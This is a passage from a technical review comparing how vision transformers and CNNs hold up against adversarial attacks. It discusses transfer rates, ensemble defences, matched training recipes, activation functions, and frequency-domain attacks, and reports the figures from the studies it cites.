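Attacks transfer very well from one ViT to another, and from one ResNet to another, when the image size is the same. An attacker who correctly guesses that the target is a transformer, and uses another transformer as the source, loses little by not having the target's weights. Any protection the transformer had in these tests depended on the attacker using a CNN as the source.

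The low rates also have causes other than the difference between attention and convolution. Examples made on BiT-M-R50x1 transfer poorly to every other model, including the larger BiT model. They fooled ResNet-152, also a CNN, less often than examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16. Image size matters too. Examples made on the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 only 28.0% of the time, less often than they fooled BiT-M-R50x1. This may be because shrinking the image to 224 pixels averages away part of the perturbation.

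The choice of attack mattered at least as much. The transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 was 7.3% for PGD, 22.2% for FGSM and 23.8% for MIM. PGD easily beats FGSM when the attacker has the target's weights, but it did much worse here. It appears to fit the perturbation to details of the source model that the target does not share.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found even less transfer at one grey level. With models pretrained on JFT-300M, examples made on ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while examples made on ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The asymmetry is in the same direction, but an attacker limited to one grey level can do very little to a model whose gradients are unavailable, so these figures are weak evidence about larger radii.

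Attackers who can query the target need no source model. Mahmood and colleagues ran RayS, which uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the plain ViTs kept between 8.2% and 14.5% accuracy, and the CNNs between 0.0% and 3.7%. On ImageNet, at the larger radius, ViT-B/16 kept 1.6% and ResNet-50 kept 3.1%.

### Pairing a transformer with a CNN

If examples made on one family rarely fool the other, a defender could use both. Mahmood and colleagues paired their largest ViT with their largest BiT and had the system choose one at random for each input. On ImageNet, examples made on the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fool that model every time and BiT-M-R152x4 26.3% of the time, an average of about 63%. Against these examples, the pair would keep about 37% accuracy, while the transformer alone keeps none. The two models are about equally accurate on clean images, so pairing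 them would not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Under RayS, an attack that doesn't use the models' weights, the pair's robust accuracy rose by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 points on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice and not from any difference between the models, because RayS chooses each step by checking whether the label has changed, and the pair can return different labels for the same picture.

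The second black-box attack depends less on consistent answers from the defence. The attacker has all the CIFAR-10 training images, labels them with the defence, trains a substitute model on those labels, and attacks the defence with adversarial images made on the substitute. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

In preliminary runs for that attack, success depended heavily on the substitute model. With a tenth of the training data, examples made on a VGG-16 (an older CNN) left ResNet-56 with 22.6% accuracy and ViT-L/16 with 84.4%. Examples made on a small ViT trained from scratch were less effective against ViT-L/16, leaving it with 92.4%, even though the two models share the same kind of architecture. When the small ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, as ViT-L/16 had been, the attack left ViT-L/16 with 53.0%.

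The pair failed once the attacker had both models' weights. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack, SAGA, that follows a weighted mixture of the two models' gradients and also uses the transformer's attention. Its average success rate was 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the main text gives 91.8%, but the detailed results in the supplement imply 87.3%. The attack depended on how the gradients were weighted. When they were weighted equally on CIFAR-10, BiT's accuracy fell to 0.1% but the ViT's stayed at 94.9%, so an evaluator who stopped there could have reported that the pair was robust. Images that fool both models are therefore common, and the low transfer rates had shown only that attacks on one model seldom find them.

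### Were the attacks poorly suited to transformers?

In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked whether examples made on transformers transfer badly because the features are weak or because the attack is. One clue was that a larger source model didn't help. At 16/255, MIM examples made on DeiT models with 5, 22 and 86 million weights fooled a ResNet-152 45.6%, 45.1% and 44.7% of the time.

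Their explanation concerns the extra token that a ViT carries through all its layers for the classifier. An ordinary attack uses only this token's final state, but the classifier can be applied to its state after every layer, which turns one 12-layer transformer into 12 classifiers. Naseer and colleagues attacked all 12 together. The token was of almost no use to the classifier in the first six layers, so they also trained a small module after each layer to adapt the intermediate states to the classifier. This training took one pass through ImageNet, with the original weights frozen.

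These are the rates at which examples made on the largest DeiT fooled ResNet-152:

| Attack | Ordinary version | All layers | All layers, with trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6% | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| MIM | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| MIM with random resizing and padding | 59.1% | 78.4% | 84.9% |

With the full method, attacks made on larger models did transfer better. The MIM rates for the three DeiT sizes were 54.0%, 61.7% and 70.2%. The trained modules contain a convolutional block, which may explain some of the improvement against CNNs, but attacking all the layers without any new training already added about 10 points with MIM. Random resizing added nearly 15 points without any change to the transformer.

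The abstract attributes the low transfer only to poor attack procedures, which goes further than the experiments support. The experiments improve attacks made on transformers, so they mostly show how easily CNNs and other transformers can be fooled. Transformers still appeared resistant to examples made on CNNs. MIM examples made on a VGG-19 fooled a ViT-L 12.8% of the time, or 16.9% with random resizing.

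The results weaken the case for pairing a ViT with a BiT. In the strongest version of the attack, examples made on DeiT fooled the ViT-L 78.9% of the time and a BiT ResNet-50 80.1% of the time. A system that chose between those two at random would be wrong on about 79.5% of the images, even though the attacker had neither model's weights and made no queries. This BiT is smaller than the one Mahmood and colleagues used on ImageNet, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly to their pair. Mondal and Jagtap's 2026 review still presents the combination as a way to improve black-box robustness.

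### From CNNs to transformers in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence on the remaining direction comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks. Most of them start from one ResNet-50, and all are limited to 16/255. The success rate counts every misclassified image, including any that the target would have got wrong anyway. Five of the attacks are enough to show the range:

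| Attack made on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum (MIM) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With random resizing and padding | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are CNNs. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when slightly altered, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed copies of the image. Both are designed to avoid the overfitting to the source model that made PGD transfer badly. The source, targets and radius are the same in every row, so the rise from 7.5% to 90.6% on the ViT comes from the attack. Images the ViT misclassified before any attack can explain little of this rise, since only 7.5% were misclassified under the plain attack.

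Using more CNNs as sources was much less effective. When Wang and colleagues attacked four CNNs at once with the basic method, the success rate on the ViT was 32.2%. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons. A study that took its transfer attack from a recent paper could therefore easily have overestimated a transformer's resistance.

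Other recent results fall between the extremes. *NAT* (2025) used a VGG-16 as the source and fooled 16 CNNs 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0% of the time. Allowing 40 queries to the target raised the transformer figure to 53.5%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reached a 71.3% success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, 21.8 points above the best earlier attack in its comparison. It attributes the earlier attacks' weakness to their being designed around CNN features. Naseer and colleagues had made a similar argument about attacks from transformers to CNNs.

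How the source model was trained also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples at 16/255 on three small CNNs and a small ViT, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Larger models without adversarial training kept 32.9% accuracy on average when the source was ordinary and 26.6% when it was adversarially trained. Adversarially trained sources also worked better for attacks from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs. An attacker can therefore find a better substitute than an ordinary classifier, and if the target is built on a public encoder, the attacker can make examples directly on that encoder.

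The asymmetry between the two directions still appears in some tests. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack succeeded much less often from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, though, the best attack from a ViT to ResNet-50 succeeded 76.8% of the time, while OPS succeeded 90.6% of the time from ResNet-50 to the ViT. These results make it hard to treat the asymmetry as a fixed property of the architectures, although they don't prove that it has reversed, because the two figures come from different attacks.

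Almost all of these rates come from attacks with a radius of 16/255, where the perturbation is often visible. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats this radius as standard but adds stricter tests, arguing that distortion alone can inflate the success rate. A transformer may therefore still resist transferred examples better than a CNN when the changes have to be small.

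It also remains harder to make a transformer return a particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of 10. The most successful image-transforming attack made on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for the ViT. OPS, which had caused some error on nine images in ten, produced the chosen label on 13.0%.

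## Transformers and CNNs trained the same way

The early studies used ready-made models, so they could not isolate the effect of attention. For *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer and a CNN themselves and made the two as alike as they could. They criticized earlier studies for comparing a ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, to a ViT-B more than three times as large. That criticism fits the Google study poorly, since some of its ResNets were larger than any of its transformers.

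They compared DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, with ResNet-50, a CNN. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and ResNet-50 76.9%.

### A lead of four points

Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ImageNet validation set. At a perturbation size of 0.26/255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%.

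Shao and colleagues had measured a transformer lead of about 35 points with the same attack at the smaller radius. Most of the difference between the studies comes from the transformers. DeiT-S kept 26 points less than their ViT-S/16, while ResNet-50 kept only 4.6 points more than their CNN. This suggests that the earlier lead had more to do with that particular ViT-S/16 and its training than with attention in general. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different ResNets and different numbers of test images.

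A lead of 4.3 points is equivalent to withstanding a perturbation only slightly larger, by less than a tenth of a grey level, if accuracy falls at the rate Benz and colleagues measured for ResNet-50. The validation set has 50,000 images, so the lead is too large to be sampling error. But there is only one figure for each model, so a second training run might not give the same lead.

The training recipes for these two models still differed. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum as its optimiser, a learning rate that fell in three steps, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a learning rate that fell smoothly. It also used three strong augmentations: RandAug applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Bai and colleagues' "unified training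 setup" therefore means that the models had the same data and training length, and nearly the same size and clean accuracy.

They trained another ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation, and it reached 76.3% accuracy on clean images. They report its performance under distribution shift but not under AutoAttack. An AutoAttack result would have been the most direct test of whether the remaining four points come from the training recipe.

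### Adversarial training and a smooth activation

Both models had zero accuracy in the test at 4/255, so it could not rank them. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained both on adversarial examples of that radius, making each example with a single PGD step to save computation. ResNet-50 trained without trouble on its usual recipe, but DeiT-S collapsed on its usual recipe, keeping only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues concluded that strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the training images too hard. When they strengthened the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S kept about 44%.

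DeiT-S was then clearly more robust than ResNet-50, until they changed one component of the CNN. All the attacks below have a radius of 4/255:

| Adversarially trained model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

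Changing ResNet-50's activation function from ReLU to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points and eliminated the transformer's lead. A network applies an activation function to each number between its layers. ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs of that period, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, has nearly the same shape, but its slope changes smoothly.

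*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had already explained why the slope matters. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find an adversarial example and then to adjust the weights. With ReLU, a tiny change in the input can switch a unit's contribution to the gradient on or off, so the gradient at one point is a poorer guide to the loss a short step away.

They tested this on a ResNet-50 by keeping ReLU when the network computed its outputs and changing only the slope used in the gradient calculation. In place of the jump they put the smooth curve

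1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

At 4/255, the ordinary ReLU network kept 33.0% accuracy under 200-step PGD. Using the smooth slope only to find the adversarial examples raised this to 34.5%. Using it only to update the weights gave 35.8%, and using it for both gave 36.9%. All the finished networks computed their outputs with ReLU, so the gains must have come from better training.

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU altogether with smooth activations. All of them gave at least 38.7%, and the best, SiLU, gave 42.3%. Extra computation did not produce similar gains with ReLU. A second attack step during training added only 0.6 points, and doubling the length of training lowered the result by 1.8 points.

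The gain from GELU is unlikely to come only from making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. In the table, the gain was larger under AutoAttack (9.1 points), which includes an attack that uses no gradients, than under 100-step PGD (8.0 points).

ReLU can also cause one-step attacks to slightly overestimate the robustness of models without adversarial training. Xie and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with one-step PGD, and the model kept 16.9% accuracy when the attack used ReLU's true slope but 12.9% with the slope of a smooth approximation. This overestimate may account for a small part of the CNNs' good results under FGSM in earlier studies.

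### What the CNN did not share

The abstract of Bai and colleagues' 2021 paper states that CNNs can match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes", but the experiments support a narrower claim. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed when the optimiser was switched to AdamW, and strong augmentation made training very unstable, sometimes to the point of complete collapse. Only the switch to GELU helped, and an activation function is arguably part of the architecture. The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S that tie in the paper's table were still trained with different optimisers and augmentation.

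Later summaries often leave this out. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) describes the finding as similar robustness when size and training scheme are similar. Mondal and Jagtap write that collapse during adversarial training is "less common in CNNs". In these experiments, though, strong augmentation caused problems for both networks. The paper describes gradually increasing the augmentation only for DeiT-S, so it's unclear whether ResNet-50 would also have trained well that way.

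Bai and colleagues also did the reverse, training DeiT-S on the ResNet recipe, with SGD and no strong augmentation. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%. A ResNet-50 with the same optimiser, augmentation and activation (GELU) reached 40.3% under the same attack, more than eight points higher.

Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since transformers need augmentation, and to SGD, which works poorly with the very uneven gradients in attention layers. Identical training can therefore produce a large gap simply because the recipe suits one network better, so the drop doesn't show that CNNs are more robust.

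### Texture patches

Among models without adversarial training, the recipe had its clearest effect under a different attack, the Texture Patch Attack, which covers parts of the image with patches from a dictionary of textures. Bai and colleagues allowed four patches, covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, although their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

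They suspected augmentation, because CutMix already trains a network on images with a piece covered up. So they retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations:

| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
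| All three, as for DeiT-S | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix alone closed the gap. With the best combination, ResNet-50 led DeiT-S by 4.7 points with four patches and 5.6 points with ten. But Bai and colleagues chose that combination from several and did not search for the best one for DeiT-S. When both networks were trained with all three kinds of augmentation, which is the fairer comparison, ResNet-50 was at 48.6% and DeiT-S at 47.7%.

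This is good evidence that a large difference between a transformer and a CNN can come entirely from training. It is weaker evidence about patch attacks in general, because this attack does not target attention. Attacks that target attention can give a different ranking, even with a single patch.

### A benchmark that favoured transformers

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also aligned the training but reached the opposite conclusion. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), and ranked transformers above CNNs on adversarial robustness. Here too the optimisers differed, with SGD for CNNs and AdamW for transformers, because transformers failed to train with SGD.

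Their main score is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every one of several attacks, counting only images it classified correctly at first. They used three attack strengths. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the limits were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at the smallest strength, 0.06% at the middle one and 0% at the largest. At the smallest strength, a wide 101-layer ResNet scored 9.6% and RepVGG-B3, another large CNN, scored 4.1%.

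The scores cover only images that each model classified correctly before the attack, which enlarges the transformer's lead. ViT-B/16 had learned poorly from the light augmentation and classified only 66.7% of clean images correctly, against 76.3% for ResNet-50, so its 22.3% amounts to about 14.8% of all test images. If the wide ResNet was 80% accurate on clean images, its 9.6% amounts to about 7.7%, and the lead shrinks from nearly 13 points to about 7. A less accurate model is also probably tested on easier images, since those are the ones it classifies correctly.

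Tang and colleagues' measurements hardly conflict with those of Bai and colleagues. Both groups found a lead for transformers at half a grey level or less, and almost nothing left at the usual test radii. In Tang and colleagues' PGD tests, DeiT was ahead of ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but already behind it at 2/255.

The remaining difference at half a grey level could still be a real effect of architecture, but attention is an unlikely cause. Like ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tiles, but it mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Its Base version scored 19.9% at the smallest strength, close to ViT-B/16. Swin uses attention within local windows, but Tang and colleagues found that it behaved more like a CNN. ViT and MLP-Mixer both start with large tiles and then let every tile affect every other.

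The different optimisers probably don't explain the ranking of the large networks. Tang and colleagues also trained some CNNs with AdamW instead of SGD, and this usually made ResNet-50 and a similar large CNN less robust. AdamW did make some small CNNs more robust. For example, it raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV3, a CNN designed for phones, from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

### When a common recipe weakens one side

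Pinto and colleagues objected that Bai and colleagues had made the two networks comparable by weakening DeiT's training. The standard DeiT recipe lasts 300 epochs and includes three more kinds of regularisation. Pinto and colleagues wrote that shortening the training and removing these made DeiT "underperform significantly". When Bai and colleagues ran the full recipe, DeiT-S reached 79.9% accuracy on clean images, three points more than in the matched pair. They tested the 300-epoch models only under distribution shift, so we don't know whether the full recipe would have widened the four-point lead.

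The benchmark by Tang and colleagues shows how much the training recipe can matter. They reported that CNNs handle corrupted images better than transformers, whereas Bai and colleagues found the reverse. With the light recipe, ViT-B/16 had a corruption score of 30.0 (higher is better), far below ResNet-50's 41.4. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with the DeiT recipe, its score rose to 41.5, which closed the gap.

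Its adversarial score at the smallest attack strength fell instead, from 22.3% to 18.7%. Measured over all test images, the score fell only from about 14.8% to 14.0%, because clean accuracy rose to 75.1%. The light recipe thus made the transformer much less robust to corruption but made little difference under attack. The objection therefore weakens the benchmark's conclusion about corruption more than its conclusion about attacks.

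Singh and colleagues made a more careful comparison for adversarially trained models. They chose ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN with 29 million weights, and ViT-S, with 22 million. They trained both on adversarial examples at 4/255, but they also tested two kinds of attack that the models had not seen in training. One limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and the other limits the sum of all the changes to 75, with pixel values from 0 to 1. These limits let an attacker change a few pixels a lot. They also tested the pair from Bai and colleagues:

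| Adversarially trained model | Each pixel value, 4/255 | Euclidean length | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, basic recipe | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ViT-S, basic recipe | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T, new first layers, basic recipe | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ViT-S, new first layers, basic recipe | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
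| ConvNeXt-T, new first layers, full recipe | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, new first layers, full recipe | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 tied only under the kind of attack they had trained on. Under the other two kinds, DeiT-S was more than 17 points ahead. This is the strongest evidence for the transformer in any of the matched comparisons, but it doesn't clearly show that attention is the cause. Singh and colleagues replaced the layer that cuts the image into tiles with a few small convolutions in both ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T. With the basic training recipe, this raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under the Euclidean limit from 28.9% to 40.2%, above the unmodified ViT-S, without adding attention.

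The rows also show that the result depends on the training recipe. The basic recipe starts from random weights and runs for 50 epochs, with random crops as the only augmentation. With it, the unmodified ConvNeXt-T led by 5.3 points under the attack used in training. The full recipe starts from a normally trained model, adds heavy augmentation and runs for 300 epochs. With that recipe and the new first layers in both networks, the CNN led by only 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues found "no clear winner".

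Their full recipe also casts doubt on the idea that heavy augmentation is incompatible with adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had found that weak augmentation worked much better for adversarially trained transformers. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch if they started from an ordinarily trained model, but training failed when they started a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. The collapses that Bai and colleagues saw may therefore have depended more on the starting point than on the architecture.

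A matched comparison is most useful as a counterexample. If a CNN without attention reaches a transformer's robust accuracy, that level of robustness does not require attention. The GELU result shows this for adversarially trained models at 4/255, and the CutMix result shows it for texture patches. A matched comparison cannot show that attention has no effect, because the shared training recipe may suit one model less well. Liu and colleagues criticised the benchmark by Tang and colleagues on similar grounds, saying that aligned settings led to inferior models.

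### Distribution shift without attention

Bai and colleagues did find one clear advantage for transformers. On ImageNet-A, the set of hard unmodified photographs, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 12.2%, compared with 3.2% for ResNet-50. The best training recipe they found for ResNet-50 raised its accuracy only to 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S's outputs gave 5.2%. DeiT-S also did better on corrupted and restyled images, whatever recipe they tried for the CNN, so they credited the "self-attention-like" architecture itself for the advantage.

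Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, disputed this a year later, although two of them had also worked on the earlier paper. They trained every model of this size with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe and borrowed three features of transformers other than attention. They cut the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels at the start, enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to as much as 11 by 11, and removed most of the activation and normalisation layers. These are the results for one of their four CNN designs, with a corruption error for which lower is better:

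| Model | Clean images | Restyled images | Corruption error | Art and cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| CNN before the changes | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| CNN with 16-pixel tiles | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| CNN with all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

With all three changes, the CNN and the other three designs all beat DeiT-S on every shifted set. This kind of robustness therefore does not require attention either, and the tiles alone account for much of the improvement.

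Wang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and their result may not hold under such attacks. When they replaced the large tiles at the start of the same CNN with a stack of small convolutions, its corruption error rose from 44.3 to 48.4. Singh and colleagues had found that the same change made adversarially trained networks more robust.

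## The explanation that transformers ignore fine detail

Shao and colleagues also tried to explain why transformers outperformed CNNs at very small radii. They argued that CNNs learn fine patterns that correlate with the labels but carry little meaning, and that attacks work mainly by disturbing those patterns. If transformers learn fewer of them, the same disturbance should do less damage. Later experiments partly support this explanation, since the perturbations that work best on CNNs differ in fineness from those that work best on transformers. However, an attacker who can choose the perturbation defeats both.

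### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times its pattern repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fur, grain and sharp edges. An image 224 pixels wide has no frequency above 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Every wave also has a magnitude (the strength of its stripes) and a phase (their position). The Fourier transform computes both. The related discrete cosine transform (DCT) gives one signed number per wave.

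In theory, transformers should favour low frequencies because attention averages information across tokens, which smooths out fine detail. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim measured a ViT's internal feature maps and found that attention layers almost always weakened the highest frequencies, while the small networks between those layers strengthened them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a proof that an attention block can only act as a low-pass filter, which favours low frequencies over high ones. Tests on filtered photographs are consistent with this. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B was more accurate than a ResNet when only low frequencies remained, but it made less use of high ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise found that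 CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than transformers do.

However, attention averages over tokens, not pixels. It smooths out differences between tiles that are 16 pixels wide, while the detail inside each tile is encoded in the 768 numbers of its token. A fine pattern that repeats identically in every tile would contribute equally to every token, so averaging would leave it unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't show that a ViT ignores fine detail, and that claim has to be tested with perturbations.

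### Filtering a finished attack

Shao and colleagues ran 40-step PGD on each model, subtracted the original image to isolate the perturbation, and took its DCT. They then set the unwanted frequencies to zero, transformed the rest back into pixels and added the result to the original image:

x_filtered = x + IDCT( M ⊙ DCT(x_PGD − x) )

M is a grid of ones and zeros that selects the frequencies to keep. The DCT of a 224 by 224 image has 224 by 224 entries. The low-pass filter kept a block of 32 by 32 entries at the low end, and the high-pass filter kept 192 by 192 at the high end. These are the accuracies at a radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255:

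| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

When the perturbation contained only high frequencies, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet kept 3.3%. With only low frequencies, the ResNet was slightly ahead, and with all frequencies, both were below 1%. A transformer's resistance to high-frequency perturbations would therefore help a defender only if the attacker were restricted to them, and ordinary PGD is not.

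Putting a ResNet in front of the transformer cut the transformer's accuracy under the high-frequency perturbation from 33.4% to 7.3%, close to that of a CNN. Shao and colleagues took this as evidence that convolution makes a network learn fragile fine patterns. But convolution can't be the only source of the weakness, because MLP-Mixer, which has no ordinary convolutional layers, had only 6.7% accuracy. The Mixer was trained on ImageNet alone and the ViTs on ImageNet-21k, so training data may account for some of the difference between them.

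The main limit of the design is that Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation only after computing it. PGD had optimized the low- and high-frequency parts together, and they did not optimize the low-frequency part again on its own. A CNN that withstands the remaining low frequencies might still fail against an attack that searched for the best low-frequency perturbation. The experiment shows which frequencies carried the damage in PGD's perturbations, not the most damage possible in each band.

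The low-pass filter also keeps far fewer frequencies than the high-pass filter, 2% compared with 73%, and about a quarter pass neither. If PGD had spread its changes evenly across frequencies, the low-frequency part would have had only about a seventh of the full perturbation's Euclidean length. Comparing the two filtered columns within one row is therefore not very informative. For ViT-L/16, the low-frequency part did almost as much damage as the high-frequency part, even though it covers so few frequencies.

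Shao and colleagues also displayed features from each network's first block, where edges and lines were obvious in the CNNs and hard to see in ViT-B/16. To get feature maps of equal size, they gave the CNNs images 224 pixels wide and the ViTs images enlarged to 1,792 pixels. Each 16-pixel tile therefore covered the width of only two pixels in the smaller image. Because the ViT was not processing the picture as it normally would, the comparison only weakly supports the hypothesis.

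### Attacks on phase and magnitude

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that standard attacks were biased against CNNs because they mostly add high-frequency noise. They built an attack that can change an image in three ways. With M now standing for the magnitudes of the image's waves and φ for their phases, the attacked image is

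X′ = F⁻¹{ M · δ_mag · e^(j(φ + δ_phase)) } + δ_pixel

F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The magnitude attack changes only δ_mag, the phase attack only δ_phase and the pixel attack only δ_pixel. Each one minimises

λ · L2(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second raises the classifier's cross-entropy loss. A smaller λ allows a stronger attack.

The size of a change in phase cannot be compared directly with the size of a change in pixel value, so Kim and colleagues compared attacks at equal image quality. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the attacked image is closer to the original. A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 grey levels, and 50 dB to about 0.8. Three other quality measures gave similar results.

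The models were ResNet50, ResNet152, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, DeiT-S and Swin-B. Every attack reached a success rate of almost 100% on every model when the changes were large enough. With smaller changes, the pixel attack was the most effective on the ResNets, and the phase attack was the most effective on the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S was more vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a CNN. Kim and colleagues attributed this to its having been trained to imitate a CNN. A DeiT-S trained without that step was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

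The ranking of the models changed with attack strength. Where the attacks succeeded fairly often, the transformers did as well as the ResNets or better under the pixel attack, but worse under the phase and magnitude attacks. Above 45 to 50 dB, where the typical change is about one grey level or less, every transformer beat the ResNets under the pixel attack, and the ViTs and DeiT-S roughly matched them under the phase and magnitude attacks. The pixel attack result fits the early studies, which found that transformers led at similarly small changes. Mondal and Jagtap describe CNNs as "relatively stable" under phase perturbations, but this is true only of the comparison at limited strength.

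Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to one frequency band while searching for the perturbation, which avoids the main weakness of the filtering experiment. On ViT-B, attacking the whole spectrum worked best and attacking only the high band worked worst, but on ResNet50, attacking only the high band worked better than attacking the whole spectrum. A perfect search over the whole spectrum would do at least as well as a search over part of it, so the ResNet50 result shows that the search was imperfect.

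The same reasoning applies to the phase and pixel attacks. Every image the phase attack produces is the original plus some change in pixel values, so the pixel attack could have reached it. When the phase attack does better on a ViT at equal image quality, the pixel attack must have missed adversarial examples. An attack that changed magnitude, phase and pixels together had the most ways to alter an image, yet it did no better than the pixel attack on any model. So part of the transformers' apparent strength under pixel attacks comes from the difficulty of finding adversarial examples.

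Kim and colleagues' explanation is similar. They moved step by step from an image to its attacked version and measured how sharply the path of the network's features turned. In their examples from ViT-B and Swin-B, the path bent sharply under the pixel attack and stayed nearly straight under the phase attack. A gradient is a better guide along a straight path. They plotted only a few images and no ResNet, so they did not compare transformers with CNNs on this measure.

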